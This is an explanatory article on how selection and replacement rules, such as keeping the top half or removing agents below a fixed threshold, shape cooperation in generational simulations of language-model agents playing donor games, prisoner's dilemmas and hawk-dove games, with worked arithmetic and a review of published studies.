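# Selection and replacement rules in evolutionary simulations of language-model agents

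## How a generational simulation of language-model agents works

A generational simulation of language-model agents is a computer experiment in which a population of agents repeatedly plays a game and changes its membership according to the agents' scores. Each agent is either a large language model (a system such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that produces text in answer to a prompt) with instructions for playing, or a short program that such a model wrote in advance. Researchers use these simulations mainly to find out whether cooperation spreads or dies out when the higher-scoring agents are the ones that remain.

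The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which began in biology. There, the value of a trait often depends on how common it is in the rest of the population. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), "evolution" also covers cultural change, meaning change in beliefs and norms over time. These simulations involve cultural change: the model's weights stay fixed between generations, and only the mix of texts, labels or settings that the agents carry changes.

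### One generation

A generation is one cycle of play, scoring, removal and replacement:

1. Each agent starts with a strategy. In some designs the model reads the rules and writes one. In others the agent has a label, such as "cooperative", and draws a strategy that a model wrote earlier under that label.
2. The agents play, usually for many rounds and often in pairs.
3. The program adds up each agent's payoffs. This total is usually the agent's fitness, the score on which everything afterwards depends.
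4. The program removes some agents.
5. It fills the empty places with new agents, each of which takes something from agents that did well enough to pass it on. Whatever passes across is the inherited trait: a strategy text, a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any task), an attitude, or a choice of model.

Steps 4 and 5 together make up the update rule. The cycle then starts again, typically with everyone's score back at its opening value.

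Real deployments are not divided into distinct generations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, suggest two ways to interpret the breaks between generations: as moments when users drop an agent that is doing worse than their peers' agents, or as moments when a provider changes the prompt or model behind an underperforming agent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Generational simulations are breeder scenarios, even when the selection rule imitates a market, because the researcher still decides what counts as success.

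### The games: donor game and prisoner's dilemma

Most of the games are social dilemmas: each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

In the donor game, one player may give up an amount *c* so that another receives a larger amount *b*. Suppose *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and two players are each donor once and recipient once. If both give, each gains 1, and if neither gives, each gains 0. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Each player therefore does better by not giving, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if neither does.

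Over many rounds, the difference in payoff between giving and not giving can become very large. Vallinder and Hughes start each agent with 10 units, double every gift, and swap the donor and recipient roles each round for 12 rounds. If no one ever gives, each agent ends with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, each recipient holds 30 units after the first round, and that sum doubles in each of the remaining 11 rounds, to 61,440. Half the agents end with that amount and half with nothing, for an average of 30,720.

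The agents never meet the same partner twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly. Indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps because others will see that it helped, can still sustain giving. One classic strategy is to give only to recipients whose record is good enough. It can resist free riders, who never give, if *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the recipient's record, *b* is what the recipient gains and *c* is what the giver gives up. If gifts are doubled, *q* must be more than one half. However, players who give to everyone do equally well among followers of this strategy, and if they become common, free riders can spread again.

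The prisoner's dilemma has both players choose at once. With the usual payoffs, the row player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so in a single round it is the better move whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. The two-player donor game above has the same structure, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

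When the game repeats over hundreds of rounds, a player can answer defection with defection. Tit-for-tat does this by cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last move. Always defecting may then no longer be the better strategy, even though defecting is still the better move in any one round taken alone.

### What makes it evolution

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. The principles can apply to prompts because Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one. Lewontin also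 did not require resources to be scarce. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the population.

Work on language-model agents usually shortens the conditions to variation, transmission and selection.

*Variation* can come from the model's own randomness. A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a weighted list of candidates, and its temperature setting controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Vallinder and Hughes set the temperature at 0.8. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so agents with the same prompt would write much the same strategy and selection would have no real differences to act on. A designer can also create variation directly by giving agents different attitudes or by having a model reword each prompt.

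*Transmission* happens through text. The program copies a label or prompt from one agent to another, or shows a new agent the survivors' strategies and prompts it to write its own. Showing is weaker than copying because it does not guarantee the correlation between parent and offspring that Lewontin's third principle requires. If the model would have written the same strategy without seeing the survivors' strategies, nothing has passed from one generation to the next.

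The update rule carries out *selection*. A neutral control eliminates selection by making removal and copying random with respect to score, while keeping the rest of the simulation the same. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) include one alongside their arithmetic markets in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

### Learning within a game

Agents can also become more cooperative without evolution. In Vallinder and Hughes's simulation, each strategy is written once per generation, but the donor sees what its recipient gave earlier before making each gift. An agent whose strategy is to match the recipient's last gift might give 20% of its holdings in round 2 and 60% in round 10 without any change in strategy. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that even their agents, which are fixed pieces of code, can adapt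 as the game goes on because the code takes the whole history of the game as input.

A rise in gifts across the rounds of one game is therefore evidence of how agents respond to each other. To find evidence of evolution, researchers have to compare generations at the same stage of play. Even this comparison needs care, because an agent that matches its partners' gifts will give more when they become more generous, even if its strategy hasn't changed.

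The clearest way to separate learning from change between generations is to make learning impossible. Pilgrim and colleagues give their agents no memory or feedback and never tell them how payment works, so any lasting change in the population has to arise between generations. They contrast this with an experiment in which bidding agents reflect on their results and rewrite their own instructions, so behaviour changes over time even though no agent replaces another.

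### The reference case: the replicator equation

The simplest mathematical account of selection assumes a very large population in which any agent may meet any other, exact copying, and numbers of copies in proportion to fitness. For each type of agent,

p′ = p × W / W̄

Here *p* is the type's current share of the population, *p′* is its share in the next generation, *W* is the type's average fitness, and *W̄* is the average fitness of the whole population. The type's share grows if *W* is greater than *W̄* and shrinks if *W* is less.

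Suppose half of a population cooperates and half defects in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and earns 3, and otherwise earns 0, so W = 1.5. A defector earns 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, so W = 3. The average is 2.25, and the cooperators' next share is 0.5 × 1.5 / 2.25, or one third. Their share then falls to 18% and 6% over the next two steps. Although selection favours the higher-earning type at every step, the average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.89 to 1.50 and continues towards 1.

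With the same equation and payoff table, cooperation can take over instead of vanishing, depending on which strategies are present. If the two types are tit-for-tat and always-defect, and the same players meet for 1,000 rounds, two tit-for-tat players average 3 per round. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then both players defect, so it averages 0.999 and the defector 1.004. From an even split, tit-for-tat grows from 50% to 67% of the population in one step. It takes over whenever it starts with more than about one agent in two thousand.

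The outcome also depends on how strongly payoff affects fitness, which can include a baseline that every agent receives regardless of play. In the single-round example, cooperators fell from 50% to 33% in the first step without a baseline. Adding 10 to everyone's fitness means they fall only to 47%, because the 1.5-point difference between the types is unchanged but makes up a smaller part of the total.

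For small steps there is a continuous version, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, apply one form of it to language-model agents:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

Here *xᵢ* is the share of type *i*, *ẋᵢ* is the rate at which that share changes, **x** is the list of all the shares, and *A* is a table of what each type earns against each other type. (Ax)ᵢ is then the expected payoff of type *i*, and xᵀAx is the population average. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner fill in the table from games between agents with three different objectives, then use the equation to calculate how the shares change, so they don't need to remove or copy actual agents.

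The replicator equation cannot introduce a type that is absent at the start, so a population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way forever. It also leaves out chance. In a real run with a dozen agents, a strategy can disappear because its only carrier drew poor partners, or spread by chance alone, which is called drift. And a model that rewrites a prompt while copying it may push the wording in one direction, even when payoffs don't favor the change. These are among the first explanations to check when a simulation departs from the equation.

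### The choices a designer makes

The designer of a simulation has to choose what new agents inherit, which agents they inherit it from, which agents are removed, how strongly payoff affects selection, how copies vary, the population size, and the number of generations.

Some selection rules depend only on how agents rank, while others also depend on their actual scores. Suppose four agents score 40, 30, 20 and 10. Truncation selection, which keeps a fixed top share, might keep the best two. A survival threshold of 15 removes only the last agent. Proportional copying picks the top agent as parent 40% of the time and the bottom agent 10% of the time. If the scores are instead 27, 26, 24 and 23, the ranking is unchanged and truncation keeps the same two agents, even though the gap between second and third could easily be noise. The threshold now removes nobody, and proportional copying gives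 the best and worst agents almost equal chances, 27% and 23%.

Variation can also enter a population without copying. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, run prisoner's dilemma tournaments that mix classic strategies with language-model agents. In one tournament, they put a randomly playing agent back in at every phase to keep the population from settling.

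The table lists four published designs. The design in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a Moran process, which at each step replaces a randomly chosen agent with a copy of another chosen by fitness.

| Choice | Vallinder and Hughes | Willis and colleagues (2025) | Willis and colleagues (2026) | Pilgrim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Donor game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Three group dilemmas | Paid arithmetic, no dilemma |
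| Inherited trait | Strategy text | Attitude: aggressive, cooperative or neutral | Model and attitude | System prompt |
| Who leaves | Lower-scoring half | One agent at random | Nobody; an imitator drops its own trait | Agents with a balance below zero |
| Who supplies the trait | All survivors, as advice | One agent | One random peer | One of the five most profitable survivors |
| How payoff counts | By rank | In proportion to the total | By the gap between two agents, with selection strength β = 1 | Through bankruptcy, then by rank |
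| How copies vary | New agent modifies the advice | They do not | 0.25% chance of a random change in each part | A model rewrites the prompt |
| Agents | 12 | 12 | 512 | 20 |
| Generations | 10 | Until one attitude remains | 2,000 | 25 |

The last row needs some caution, because the number of agents replaced per generation differs greatly between designs. Ten generations in Vallinder and Hughes's design include nine changeovers of six agents each, which create 54 new agents. The Moran process takes 54 generations to create as many.

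The studies in the table also differ in nearly every row and use different models, so it is hard to attribute a difference in their outcomes to the update rule. For example, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the 12-agent Moran design with newer models. The outcomes seemed to conflict with those of the 512-agent simulation, and Zúñiga Bolívar left open whether the selection mechanism or the population size was responsible.

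## Keeping the top-scoring share of agents

Under truncation selection, the program sorts the agents by score, keeps the top share *s*, and fills the empty places with new agents based on the survivors. Suppose one type of agent makes up a share *p* of the population and outscores everyone else, and the program copies every survivor equally often. The type's share in the next generation is

p′ = p / s, up to a maximum of 1

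If the type scores below everyone else, it gets only the survivors' places that the others leave free:

p′ = (p − (1 − s)) / s, or 0 if that is negative

When half the agents survive, a winning type doubles every generation. One agent among 12 becomes 2, then 4, then 8, then all 12.

These formulas don't depend on the size of the payoff gap. A strategy that earns 101 units while everyone else earns 100 spreads as fast as one that earns 1,000. Under proportional copying, the same one-unit advantage would move a single agent's type from 8.33% of the population to 8.41%. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation took cooperators from 50% to 33% in one step. Truncation at one half takes them from 50% to zero, and adding a baseline to everyone's fitness doesn't slow this down.

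### The donor-game experiment

The best-known use of truncation with language-model agents is the experiment that Vallinder and Hughes released in December 2024. Each run took 12 agents using the same model through 10 generations, with the top half surviving each time. The five main runs per model cost $10.21 each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $0.09 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and $6.90 for GPT-4o, or $86 in total.

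Before play, the model generated brief step-by-step reasoning and then a one-sentence strategy for each new agent. The prompt for each donation contained the donor's strategy, both players' current holdings and a short trace of earlier gifts. The trace started with what the recipient gave in the previous round, followed by what that gift's receiver had given in the round before, and went back at most three steps. From this trace, a donor can tell whether a recipient refused to help a generous agent or a stingy one. In theories of indirect reciprocity, the norms that keep cooperation stable depend on that distinction, because refusing to help someone with a bad record should not damage one's own record.

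The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to stop giving in the last one. Vallinder and Hughes also say the pairings were arranged so that no two agents meet twice. Taken literally, that is impossible for 12 agents over 12 rounds, because each agent has only 11 possible partners, and only six of them are ever in the opposite role, since donors and recipients swap roles every round. Repeat meetings would not necessarily allow direct repayment, though. The agents have no memory beyond the prompt, so a donor could see that the recipient had recently given to it only if the same pair met in consecutive rounds.

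The six survivors stayed in the population. New agents modified advice that included the survivors' strategies and final scores and described the survivors as the best-performing half.

Besides telling agents to maximise their own units, the instructions also stated the selection rule, that the "best-performing half of agents will survive to the next generation". Truncation could therefore affect behaviour before it removed any agents, since an agent trying to survive has a reason to improve its rank as well as its total. Rerunning the experiment without stating the rule would show how much of the behaviour comes from knowing it.

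### Why each generation plays twice

If every donor gives everything in every round, the six last-round recipients end with 61,440 units each and the six last-round donors end with nothing. Selecting agents by rank after one game would keep the six recipients, even though all 12 agents played the same way.

Vallinder and Hughes dealt with this by running the game twice per generation. Holdings and traces reset to their starting values between games, and each agent is a last-round recipient in one of them. The program then ranks agents by their average score. Every universal giver averages (61,440 + 0) / 2 = 30,720.

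That removes the advantage of receiving last, but universal givers then all tie, so selection has nothing to act on. The same happens whenever all agents give the same fixed share. If everyone always gives half, a last-round recipient ends with 577 units and a last-round donor with 211, so every agent averages 394.

Truncation still replaces six agents when all scores are tied. The program's arbitrary ordering of equal scores determines which six, yet the next prompt still describes the survivors as the best performers. When every agent cooperates fully, agents are therefore replaced quickly but without selection, and unconditional givers can spread by drift until the population is vulnerable to free riders again.

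Playing twice also leaves a good deal of luck in the ranking, because the holdings grow so fast. In the population where everyone gives half, the last gift supplies 422 of the last recipient's 577 units. If one donor gives 40% instead of 50% in the last round of one of the two games, that donor's average rises from 394 to 415, the highest of all, and the recipient's falls to 352, the lowest. The donor is then certain to survive and the recipient to be removed, while the other ten agents tie for the remaining five places. Nobody can respond to the smaller gift, because no rounds remain.

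### Results for the three models

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average resources rose over the generations. GPT-4o's fell in all five runs, though by a tiny absolute amount. Gemini 1.5 Flash's results varied from run to run, and several runs rose at first and then crashed. In the short version of the paper that Vallinder and Hughes presented at AAMAS 2025, a conference on multi-agent systems, the graphs of individual runs use a scale of 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

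These differences in resources make the differences in behaviour look larger than they are. If every donor gives the same share of its holdings at every turn, the averages after 12 rounds are:

| Share given at every turn | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Raising the share given from 50% to 80% multiplies average resources by almost 14. A graph of the share itself would rise much more gently and would show that even Claude's best populations were well short of giving everything.

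Two of Claude's five runs also failed to develop cooperation. First-generation agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in those runs, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a population inevitably ends in mutual defection. That could be right, but five runs are weak evidence for it. If first-generation giving were unrelated to the outcome, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed.

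The strategies grew more complicated in all three models. One Claude agent in the first generation donated 40% at first, then the average of the donations it could see, kept between 10% and 70%. A Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with 62% and used a weighted average, a penalty for stingy recipients, a random adjustment and limits of 28% and 89%. It also planned to give more in the last 14% of rounds, but it could not do so because it did not know how many rounds there were. This unused clause did not lower the agent's score, so selecting by score did not work against it. GPT-4o's strategies also became more elaborate, while their opening donations shrank, in one pair of examples from 20% to 6%.

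To see whether selection favoured generosity, Vallinder and Hughes took the best run of each model and compared how much survivors and non-survivors had given. More generous agents had the advantage at six of the nine changeovers between generations in the Claude run and at two in the GPT-4o run. This is consistent with the idea that Claude's agents had learned to reward givers. However, if generosity had no effect on survival, a result of six or more out of nine would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and these were the runs with the best final results. Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak.

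### Ranking within one group penalises giving

There is a reason to expect the effect to be weak. Suppose a donor gives up *x* units and the recipient receives *m* times as much. The donor falls *x* units behind the ten agents who were not involved, and (*m* + 1)*x* behind the recipient. Nobody falls behind the donor. Compared with the average of a group of *n* agents, the donor's position changes by

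−x − (m − 1)x / n

With 12 agents and a gift of 10 units, the donor loses 10.8 units relative to the average when gifts double, and 11.7 when they triple. A larger multiplier makes the group richer but the donor's relative position slightly worse. So no multiplier makes unconditional giving advantageous under truncation when all the ranked agents are in the same group.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove a similar result for a different game. Six players hold 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120, everyone loses their savings with probability *p*. For two players *i* and *j* in the same game, who contribute *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* in total, the difference in expected payoff is

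uᵢ − uⱼ = c(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where *c* is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − *p* if it did not. Someone who contributed 18 units therefore finishes 2 units ahead of someone who contributed 20 if the group succeeds. If the group fails and *p* is 0.9, the expected difference is 0.2 units, still in favour of the person who gave less. Only when the loss is certain does the lower contributor have no advantage.

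The penalty can disappear once agents from different groups compete. Huynh and colleagues measured how five models played together and used the payoffs to calculate which would prevail if agents copied peers with higher payoffs. In a population consisting of a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At *p* = 0.9, the populations that selection produced reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The change occurred at a population of only seven or eight. This copying rule is not truncation, but the same argument about ranks within a group applies to both, and the 12 agents in the donor game form one group.

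Giving can still raise an agent's score in the donor game if later donors reward it. Suppose an agent gives one extra unit, and later donors who see this give it *g* extra units in return. With a multiplier of *m*, the agent receives *mg*, so it gains overall if *g* is greater than 1/*m*. When gifts double, later donors must return more than half a unit for each extra unit given. The generous agent may still score below the recipient, but it only has to finish in the top half to survive. This is the only case in which a higher multiplier helps a giver's rank, and it does so by reducing how much later donors must give in return.

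Apart from luck, cooperation can rise under this rule in two ways. Generous agents may rank well because enough other agents reward generosity, or the model may write more generous strategies for new agents than the survivors had. Vallinder and Hughes noticed signs of the second in Claude's best run and did not rule it out as the explanation.

### Adding punishment

In a variant of the experiment, a donor could spend *x* units to take 2*x* away from the recipient. Claude's average resources rose somewhat compared with the original game, Gemini's fell substantially, and GPT-4o's changed little.

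Claude hardly used punishment, so using it well doesn't easily explain Claude's higher average. Vallinder and Hughes report punishment in 0.06% of Claude's encounters, 1.65% of GPT-4o's and 14.29% of Gemini's. Twelve agents have six encounters per round, or 7,200 over five full runs with two games per generation, so Claude's rate amounts to about four punishments in total. The threat might have made agents more generous, since the prompt warned them that others could punish them. But Claude's runs varied so much in both versions that the higher average could also be chance.

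Under truncation, an agent can benefit from punishing another even when this does nothing to enforce cooperation. Suppose only six agents survive, and the sixth, seventh and eighth have scores of 104, 100 and 90. If the seventh gives up 5 points to take 10 from the sixth, it ends with 95 to the sixth's 94 and survives in its place. Both agents have lower scores than before, and the sixth need not have done anything wrong. If survival depended only on an agent's own score, the seventh would only lose by punishing.

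*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a more recent parallel to Gemini's heavy use of punishment, in a public-goods game where players pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of what players had to spend. In human experiments, it usually raises contributions. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in two models that never punished. This suggests that overusing punishment can do damage even without the incentive that ranking provides.

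### Changing the settings

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the main experiment with gifts multiplied by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2. Claude's cooperation still rose, Gemini's barely changed and GPT-4o's fell. We would expect this from the rank argument if giving were unconditional, because no multiplier helps in that case. The multiplier should matter more for conditional giving, because the response a giver needs from later donors falls from two thirds of a unit to one third as the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3. The results do not show which process was at work, because cooperation could rise at every multiplier but at different speeds.

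Shortening the trace had a clearer effect. When donors could see only the recipient's last gift, cooperation emerged less strongly with Claude, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. Knowing how the recipient's partners had behaved seems to have helped, either because it let donors judge more fairly or because it showed them more of what was normal in the population.

They did not report varying the survival share, although it defines the rule. Changing it would alter several things at once. If three of the 12 agents survived instead of six, a winning strategy could quadruple in a generation instead of doubling, there would be nine new strategies instead of six, and each new agent would see three examples instead of six. If nine survived, a winning strategy could grow by only a third, there would be three new strategies, and each new agent would see nine examples. To isolate the strength of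 selection, a designer would have to hold the number of examples constant, for instance by showing each new agent the strategies of three randomly chosen survivors.

### Work since 2024

All three models date from 2024, and the results are best treated as a record of how those models behaved under one set of prompts. No one appears to have published a replication of the 12-agent donor game with newer models. Researchers have instead adapted parts of the design for other studies.

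*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also uses a donation game in which no two agents meet more than once, but studies whether public gossip can sustain giving among self-interested agents. Pilgrim and colleagues added the neutral condition to their arithmetic markets because the donor-game experiment could not separate the effect of selection from a bias in how the model wrote new strategies.

Vallinder and Hughes returned to the question with Celiktemel and five other researchers in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. This result is expected from the rank argument, and it suggests that Claude's rise in the 2024 experiment needs its own explanation rather than being a general consequence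 of keeping the best performers. Willis and colleagues found something similar in their 512-agent simulation, where groups of four preserved more cooperation than groups of 64 in two of three games.

Newer evidence also suggests that reputation alone may not be enough to sustain cooperation when different models play together. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation in mixed populations of language-model agents. A reputation mechanism raised collective welfare from 7% to 23% of the way to the best possible outcome, while contracts between the agents recovered 80%. These figures come from different games, so they are little help in judging whether the donor-game results would hold up today, but they make it risky to assume that better models will automatically make good use of a record of past gifts.

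### Games that should settle on a mixture

Truncation can also fail to reach a stable mixture of strategies, a problem that researchers in evolutionary computing found long before there were language-model agents. In some games, each of two strategies does better when it is rare, so selection should lead to a stable mixture in which both earn the same.

Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, tested which selection methods reach such mixtures. Proportional copying, the standard method in evolutionary game theory, reaches them. Truncation, linear ranking, tournament selection and two related methods never did. Under these methods, populations settled at stable points that game theory does not predict, moved in cycles, or became chaotic. Boltzmann selection, which makes an agent's chance of being copied rise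 exponentially with its payoff, reached the mixture only when selection was weak enough. Stronger selection led to cycles or chaos.

The hawk-dove game shows why. Two players compete for a prize worth 2. Two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that costs 4, so each earns (2 − 4) / 2 = −1 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share it and get 1 each. In a large population where a share *p* are hawks, the average payoffs are

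hawk: 2 − 3p

dove: 1 − p

These are equal at *p* = 0.5. With fewer hawks than that, hawks earn more, and with more hawks, doves do.

*Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Tiňo, Chong and Yao, 2012) gives equations for several of these methods. For a population that starts with 40% hawks, the equations produce the following percentages of hawks over the next four generations. The proportional rule includes a baseline of 1 to keep fitness from going negative.

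| Selection method | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | 40 | 42.9 | 45.0 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Replace the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter | 40 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| Keep the best half and copy each survivor once | 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Linear ranking: the better type has twice the weight | 40 | 57.1 | 40 | 57.1 | 40 |
| Tournament: copy the better of two agents drawn at random | 40 | 64 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.4 |

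Proportional copying slows down as the population nears 50% hawks, because the payoff gap between hawks and doves shrinks there. The other methods depend only on which type has the higher payoff, so they make a large correction even when the gap is almost zero, overshoot the 50% mixture, and then correct in the other direction.

Keeping the best half can also magnify tiny differences between starting populations. A population that starts with 30.0% hawks has 80% after eight generations, while one that starts with 30.1% has about 6%. The gap between them doubles each generation until they fall on opposite sides of 50%. The donor-game experiment used the same survival share and almost the same number of generations.

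The equations assume an infinitely large population. Tǐno and colleagues proved that, for truncation and several other rank-based methods, the resulting paths need not match those of any finite population, however large. Computer simulations of the equations have a similar weakness. In the version that keeps the best half, each generation uses up one binary digit of the starting share, so a program that stores 50 digits retains no information about the start after 50 generations. The proof depends on paths that land exactly on the mixture, which might be very rare, but Tǐno and colleagues argue that one counterexample is enough and that, in this hawk-dove case, starting points that lead to such paths lie arbitrarily close to any other starting point.

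In a small population, the equations can be misleading. Suppose 12 agents each play every other agent once. Because no agent plays itself, hawks and doves earn the same when there are 7 hawks, not 6. If the program keeps the best six agents and copies each once, a population with 4 hawks goes to 8, then back to 4, and keeps alternating. A population with 3 hawks goes to 6. Hawks still score higher than doves there, so all six survivors are hawks, and the next generation has 12 hawks. Every agent then earns −1 per game, the worst average the game allows, and no dove remains to copy. The rule eliminates the doves even though the game has a stable mixture, and it does so without bad luck or any change in the strategies.

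This does not affect every cooperation game. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, unconditional defectors earn more than cooperators at any proportion, so truncation and proportional copying reach the same end point at different speeds. Games with a shared target are more likely to be affected, because agents who hold back can score higher while others cover the shortfall but lose that advantage once too many hold back. If cooperation in such a game swings from one generation to the next, a designer can rerun it from the same starting strategies with proportional copying. If the swings disappear, the ranking probably caused them, rather than anything the agents had learned.

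## Removing agents that fall below a fixed line

Under a survival threshold, the program removes every agent whose score or balance falls below a fixed value. The threshold can represent bankruptcy, starvation or a minimum acceptable performance. An agent doesn't have to beat any other to survive, so all of them may survive, or none. Finishing far above the threshold brings no extra benefit. Some designs then replace the removed agents with copies of survivors, as the arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues do after bankruptcies, while others let the population grow and shrink.

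Game theorists often use "truncation" for this rule as well. They call a fixed line independent truncation and a fixed surviving share dependent truncation.

### The same scores under two rules

Suppose six agents each play every other agent once, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. One program keeps the top three agents, while another removes any agent that scores less than 10.

| Defectors among the six | Each cooperator scores | Each defector scores | Top half keeps | A line of 10 keeps |
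|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | – | 3 cooperators | All 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 25 | 1 defector, 2 cooperators | All 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 2 defectors, 1 cooperator | 2 defectors |
| 6 | – | 5 | 3 defectors | Nobody |

If each survivor is copied once, the top-half rule turns one defector into two in the next generation, then four, then six. With a fixed line at 10, all six agents survive every generation, so the population stays at one defector and five cooperators. Adding a second defector lowers the cooperators' scores to 9, which removes them, and copies of the two defectors fill the population. In the next generation every agent scores 5, and the population dies out. The top-half rule would have kept the six defectors going indefinitely.

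A fixed line removes a population of all defectors and spares a population of all cooperators only if it is set above 5 and no higher than 15. A line at 4 spares both populations, and a line at 16 removes both.

A designer who uses a fixed line and discards extinct runs can create the appearance of cooperation. In this example, every population that starts with two or more defectors dies out, so every surviving run has at least five cooperators, even though no agent learned to cooperate and no cooperative strategy spread. The results should therefore include extinct runs.

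A fixed line also removes the penalty that ranking places on giving. A donor 30 units above the line can give those units away without risking removal, however far it falls behind the recipient. The gift may save a recipient that would otherwise have fallen below the line. If the population size is fixed, though, saving a defector prevents a copy of the donor from taking the defector's place, so types still compete for shares of the population.

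Holdings grow so quickly in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game that it is hard to decide where to set a line measured in units. A line of 300 units would remove everyone in a population that always gives 20% of its holdings and nobody in one that always gives 80%, so the same line would be too harsh for one language model and have no effect on another.

### Populations that stop changing

Once no agent falls below the line, the program replaces none of them and the mixture of strategies stops changing. Zhang and Morsky (2025), in *Worst-case control via linear programming*, call the set of mixtures where this happens a safe space. They assume that agents play so many games that luck averages out.

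Their example is a hawk-dove game with different payoffs from the one in the previous section. If a share *h* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: 45 − 70h

dove: 15 − 10h

Hawks and doves score equally when half the population are hawks, and proportional copying would move the population towards that mixture. But if agents scoring below 3 are removed, a population with up to 60% hawks does not change. If 80% are hawks, every hawk scores −11 and is removed at once, leaving only doves.

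With a line at 12, the safe range shrinks to populations with at most 30% hawks. At 40%, hawks earn 17 and doves 11, so the doves disappear. The hawks then fight only each other, earn −25 each, and die out too. If the line is above 15, no mixture is safe.

A steady level of cooperation under a fixed threshold is weak evidence that cooperation and defection are in balance, because the population may have started with a mixture in which no agent falls below the threshold. A designer can check by starting runs from several different mixtures. If each run keeps its starting mixture, the threshold is not selecting between cooperators and defectors.

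### How luck interacts with the height of the line

In most agent experiments, luck does not average out, so some agents of a type clear the line and others do not. If *S* is the fraction of a type that survives and *S̄* is the fraction of the whole population that survives, the type's next share is

p′ = p × S / S̄

This has the same form as the replicator equation, with the chance of survival in place of average payoff. Two types with the same average payoff can therefore have very different chances of survival if one has more variable payoffs.

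Bauch and Morsky (2016), in *Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation*, analyzed a fixed threshold in a well-mixed population. If payoffs vary by the same amount in every pairing of strategies, the threshold yields the replicator equation. If the amount differs between pairings, the right choice of threshold can make any boundary fixed point stable or unstable. A boundary fixed point is an equilibrium in which at least one strategy is absent, such as a population of only cooperators. It is stable if a few newcomers with an absent strategy would die out.

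For example, suppose cooperators earn 3 on average in a population of cooperators, with a standard deviation of 1. A few defectors earn 5 on average, but with a standard deviation of 4. If payoffs follow a normal distribution and defectors start at 1% of the population, one generation gives:

| Line | Cooperators surviving | Defectors surviving | Defectors' next share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.86% |
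| 4 | 15.9% | 59.9% | 3.67% |

Defectors earn more on average in both cases, yet they decline when the line is at 1. They can invade a population of cooperators only when the line is above about 2.33.

A lenient line favours low-variance strategies because it removes only agents with unusually bad results, which variable strategies produce more often. A harsh line favours high-variance strategies because only unusually good results clear it. If one agent always earns 100 and another earns 40 or 160 with equal probability, a line at 80 never removes the steady agent and removes the variable one half the time. Raising the line to 120 always removes the steady agent, while the variable one still survives half the time.

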